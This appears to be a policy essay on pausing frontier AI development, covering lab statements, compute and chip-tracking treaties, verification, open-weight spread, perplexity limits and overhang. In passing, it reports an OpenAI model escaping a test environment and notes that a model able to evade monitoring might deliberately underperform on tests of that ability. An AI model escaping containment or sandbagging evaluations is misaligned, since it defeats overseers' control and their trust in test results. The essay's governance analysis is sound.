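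In June 2026, Anthropic's position on a pause depended on its rivals. *When AI Builds Itself*, which Quartz (2026) attributes to the company's co-founder Jack Clark and to Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, states that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as quoted by Lawfare, if the company's leading rivals did the same in a way that others could check. This stated expectation is weaker than a promise, and the condition is demanding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to take part.

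By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is consistent with the June offer if he doubts that anyone could verify a Chinese pause. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A makes the same choice when a disaster would cost more than $1,200 billion.

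When China grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, it protected people flying on Chinese airlines whether or not the United States followed. Those airlines could use other aircraft, and no rival gained much. But a country that halted its own AI developers would still be exposed to models built elsewhere, and its companies would lose customers and investors to foreign competitors. A halt would still give it some protection, because some accidents come from a company's own unreleased models. OpenAI unilaterally stopped training in September after one of its models got out of a test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's leaders later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost".

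In 2012, flu researchers paused their H5N1 experiments together, even though they worked in several countries and competed to publish first. Some had to wait while colleagues elsewhere restarted. But the researchers risked a delayed paper, whereas an AI company that pauses could lose its place in the market.

### Hidden training and visible chips

A model's weights are a file that is easy to copy, and a better training method may fit in a few pages of mathematics. Methods in biology are also easy to copy, and in 2018 a team in Shenzhen edited human embryos while evading supervision. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than editing an embryo, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

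AI development is easier to hide than a missile silo, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told the site that tracking private data centres and algorithm research around the world would be far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities. He also thought Anthropic's June post was mostly marketing.

Several proposals rely on controlling chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would enforce a limit on the size of a training run, or work only under a licence. A registry would track each chip from the factory to its owner, sellers would verify their buyers' identities, and governments could limit production and exports. They prefer compute limits over tests for dangerous abilities, because such tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

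A fixed compute limit goes out of date because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit whenever a model uses less compute to match the best earlier results. They acknowledge that controls built into hardware, in particular, are not ready to use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more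 than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections.

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage half of that in training. At that rate, the sixteen chips allowed under the chip limit would need about four years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, which is slow enough to make cheating unattractive. But about 250 chips could do it in three months. They would cost around $8 million and draw a few hundred kilowatts, which wouldn't be hard to hide in an industrial building. The largest training runs are easy to see, but with a limit this low, inspectors would also have to catch small ones, and for that they would have to depend on knowing who had bought the chips.

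The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, because models could otherwise keep improving within the compute limit. Checking what researchers are working on is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and has no political support yet. They think the plan would work technically if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

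Another proposal is based on "breakout time", an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would permit only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two or three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. This limit allows for each better model speeding up work on the next. Engineers can calculate how long a set of centrifuges needs to enrich uranium, but no comparable calculation exists for AI. Under the proposal's assumptions, AI may also be able to improve itself without human help in one or two years. If so, the safety margin is already gone, and governments would have to order companies to destroy some of their best models.

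Putting inspectors inside the companies may be simpler. Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, as some bank supervisors do, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. Inspectors on site could see changes in training methods that satellites and electricity meters wouldn't reveal. But they can't check a laboratory that refuses to admit them, and no international authority can force it to let them in. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

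### Copies that nobody can take back

Tesla could correct recalled cars with remote updates, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change or delete the copies people have downloaded. In the autumn of 2026, people who follow the field estimated that the best open-weight models were roughly six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues had earlier estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a developer elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up.

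Open-weight models may be falling further behind the best models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many test results into one score. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year, while Epoch had earlier measured 16.6 points a year for the best models of any kind. If both trends continued, open-weight models would fall two or three months further behind each year. This estimate is rough because the two trends may not cover the same period.

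Capabilities also spread from closed models through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is a quick and cheap way to get within a generation or two of the leaders, and Chinese companies have relied on it heavily. Switching off a closed model would stop other developers from collecting more answers, though they would keep the ones they already had. Developers may also reach the same ability by other routes. For example, weaker models matched Fable 5 on the tasks that led to its suspension.

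The H5N1 teams published their methods halfway through the pause that virologists began in 2012, so the pause could prevent only further experiments. Similarly, a worldwide halt on AI development could stop anyone from building a more capable model, but every model already released would remain in use. Even a ban on using the released models would take time to work, because a company that has built one into its products has to test a replacement before switching. If these models can already do serious harm, other defences would have to deal with it, such as fixing the software flaws that attackers use the models to find.

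The timing of a halt matters more for AI than for aircraft. Regulators can remove nearly all the danger from an aircraft by grounding it, even after it has flown for years, but they have to act on an open-weight model before its release. If only the leading AI companies stop, the developers trailing them will catch up within months and then move ahead.

### No agreed measure of danger

AI has no agreed measure for triggering a halt, as stock markets do with the S&P 500. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text.

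To calculate perplexity, researchers run the model on text it wasn't trained on and record the probability *p* that it gave to each word that actually came next. (Models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The average of −ln *p* is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20.

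Pachocki published OpenAI's scores and proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin noted that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

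*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December, gave the same kind of measurements for Anthropic's models. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three problems with using this one as a limit.

Perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic gave them combined capability scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,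 which came out almost three years apart. A cap set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

Kaplan's second problem is that a company could cheat by changing its training so that perplexity looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be very capable at everything else. An auditor would notice that, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained on unusual data, because the company might have honest reasons to do either.

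The third problem is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Ivanov studied 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the overall rise of 13.3 points a year (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap that stopped companies from improving pretraining would cut the speed of progress roughly in half. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because companies would move money and staff to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears.

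Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to measure. A model that can evade monitoring might also deliberately do badly on a test of that ability. Larsen and colleagues, who want AI to slow down, would accept a perplexity limit despite its faults if a reasonable third party enforced it. They think it would be harder to cheat than a rule requiring each company to write a convincing safety case, and that developers could improve the standard later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much weight to AI's share of the work of building new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

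Other industries have halted without an agreed measure. Nobody had specified what would trigger a grounding of the 737 MAX, and European regulators closed airspace in 2010 without knowing how much ash an engine could survive, then agreed on a limit within a week. But perplexity would be a less reliable automatic trigger than the S&P 500, because an AI company would calculate its own perplexity using its own data, whereas no single trader can easily move the index by 7%. A false alarm would also do much more harm, since a developer that reached its limit might wait months to resume, while share trading restarts after 15 minutes.

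### A rush of progress after the pause

Some people who worry about AI also worry that developers might advance very quickly after a pause, because chips would keep getting better and researchers would keep having ideas while it lasted. This unused potential is called an overhang.

Suppose capability normally grows by 10 points a year and becomes dangerous at 25 points. Without a pause, developers reach that level in two and a half years. If they pause for two years and then advance at 30 points a year, they reach it in two years and ten months, only four months later. They also cover the last 10 points in four months instead of a year, which leaves much less time to study models that are almost dangerous. If progress restarts at its old speed, the pause delays the danger by the full two years.

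To find out which is more likely, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for the same pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't improve much until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it didn't quite reach its old trend. Progress in optical cables also stopped and then caught up, but the delay was technical, because the next design needed three improvements at once.

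AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare, and none of them applies equally well to every kind of AI pause:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. The rules that followed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA are still stricter than those before it. Most of the halts in other industries fit this pattern too. Deepwater drilling and Japan's reactors came back slowly and under tougher rules.
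- Investors and skilled people leave a banned field. This was probably a bigger danger for AI in 2023 than in 2026, when the leading companies had large revenues from models they were already selling.
- Fewer people buy the equipment, so it improves more slowly. This might happen if a pause also stopped people from using AI. But many advocates of pacing would let companies go on serving customers, who would still need chips.

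The search is useful evidence that a rush isn't inevitable. It can't rule one out, because few of the technologies had been stopped by a government and then released, and hardly any were as valuable as AI. AI Impacts notes that somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier if the land speed record had mattered more.

The type of limit also affects the overhang. Larsen and colleagues argue that under a perplexity cap, companies would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. Someone could leak or steal these methods, or a company could break the agreement and leap ahead. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms too. Moving compute from research to customers, as others have proposed, avoids some of these risks but leaves chips that a company could quickly move back. Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down, because a later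 rush would make the slowdown harmful overall only if it outweighed the time gained, and the limits might never be lifted all at once.

Boeing kept making the 737 MAX during the grounding and built up an overhang of stored aircraft. These did not all enter service when the order ended, because each first needed new software and checks. The stock exchange also reopened in stages in 1914. A staged restart could similarly limit a rush in AI if somebody had the power to hold developers to the stages.

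### Two conclusions from the same differences

Sceptics conclude that a halt would fail, and their argument is strongest when they combine these differences. Developers compete with one another, so they have a reason to cheat, and they could do so with small training runs. The longer a pause lasts, the more they could gain by cheating, because there would be a stock of unused methods to exploit. SiliconANGLE warned that without very strong verification and China's cooperation, other countries would ignore a pause and take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations described Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. On this view, a country that paused would give up its lead without making the world safer.

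One could instead conclude from the same differences that governments should start preparing now, because a halt would be harder to improvise. Chip makers can't add tamper-proof controls to chips they have already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the longer countries wait, the more owners and suppliers there will be, making chips harder to track. In 2010, regulators got an ash limit from engine manufacturers after only a few days of argument. Measuring AI progress is harder, and developers who are about to lose money are badly placed to do it fairly. Developers have less to lose by agreeing on a limit before anyone knows which of them it will stop first.

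Sceptics can argue that preparing for a halt carries its own risks. A worldwide register of chips and a power to forbid research would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian control. A badly chosen limit could also become hard to remove, as the rule against flying through any volcanic ash did. These objections are strongest against permanent controls on research and weaker against embedded evaluators and published perplexity scores, which don't commit anyone to a halt and which Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to provide.
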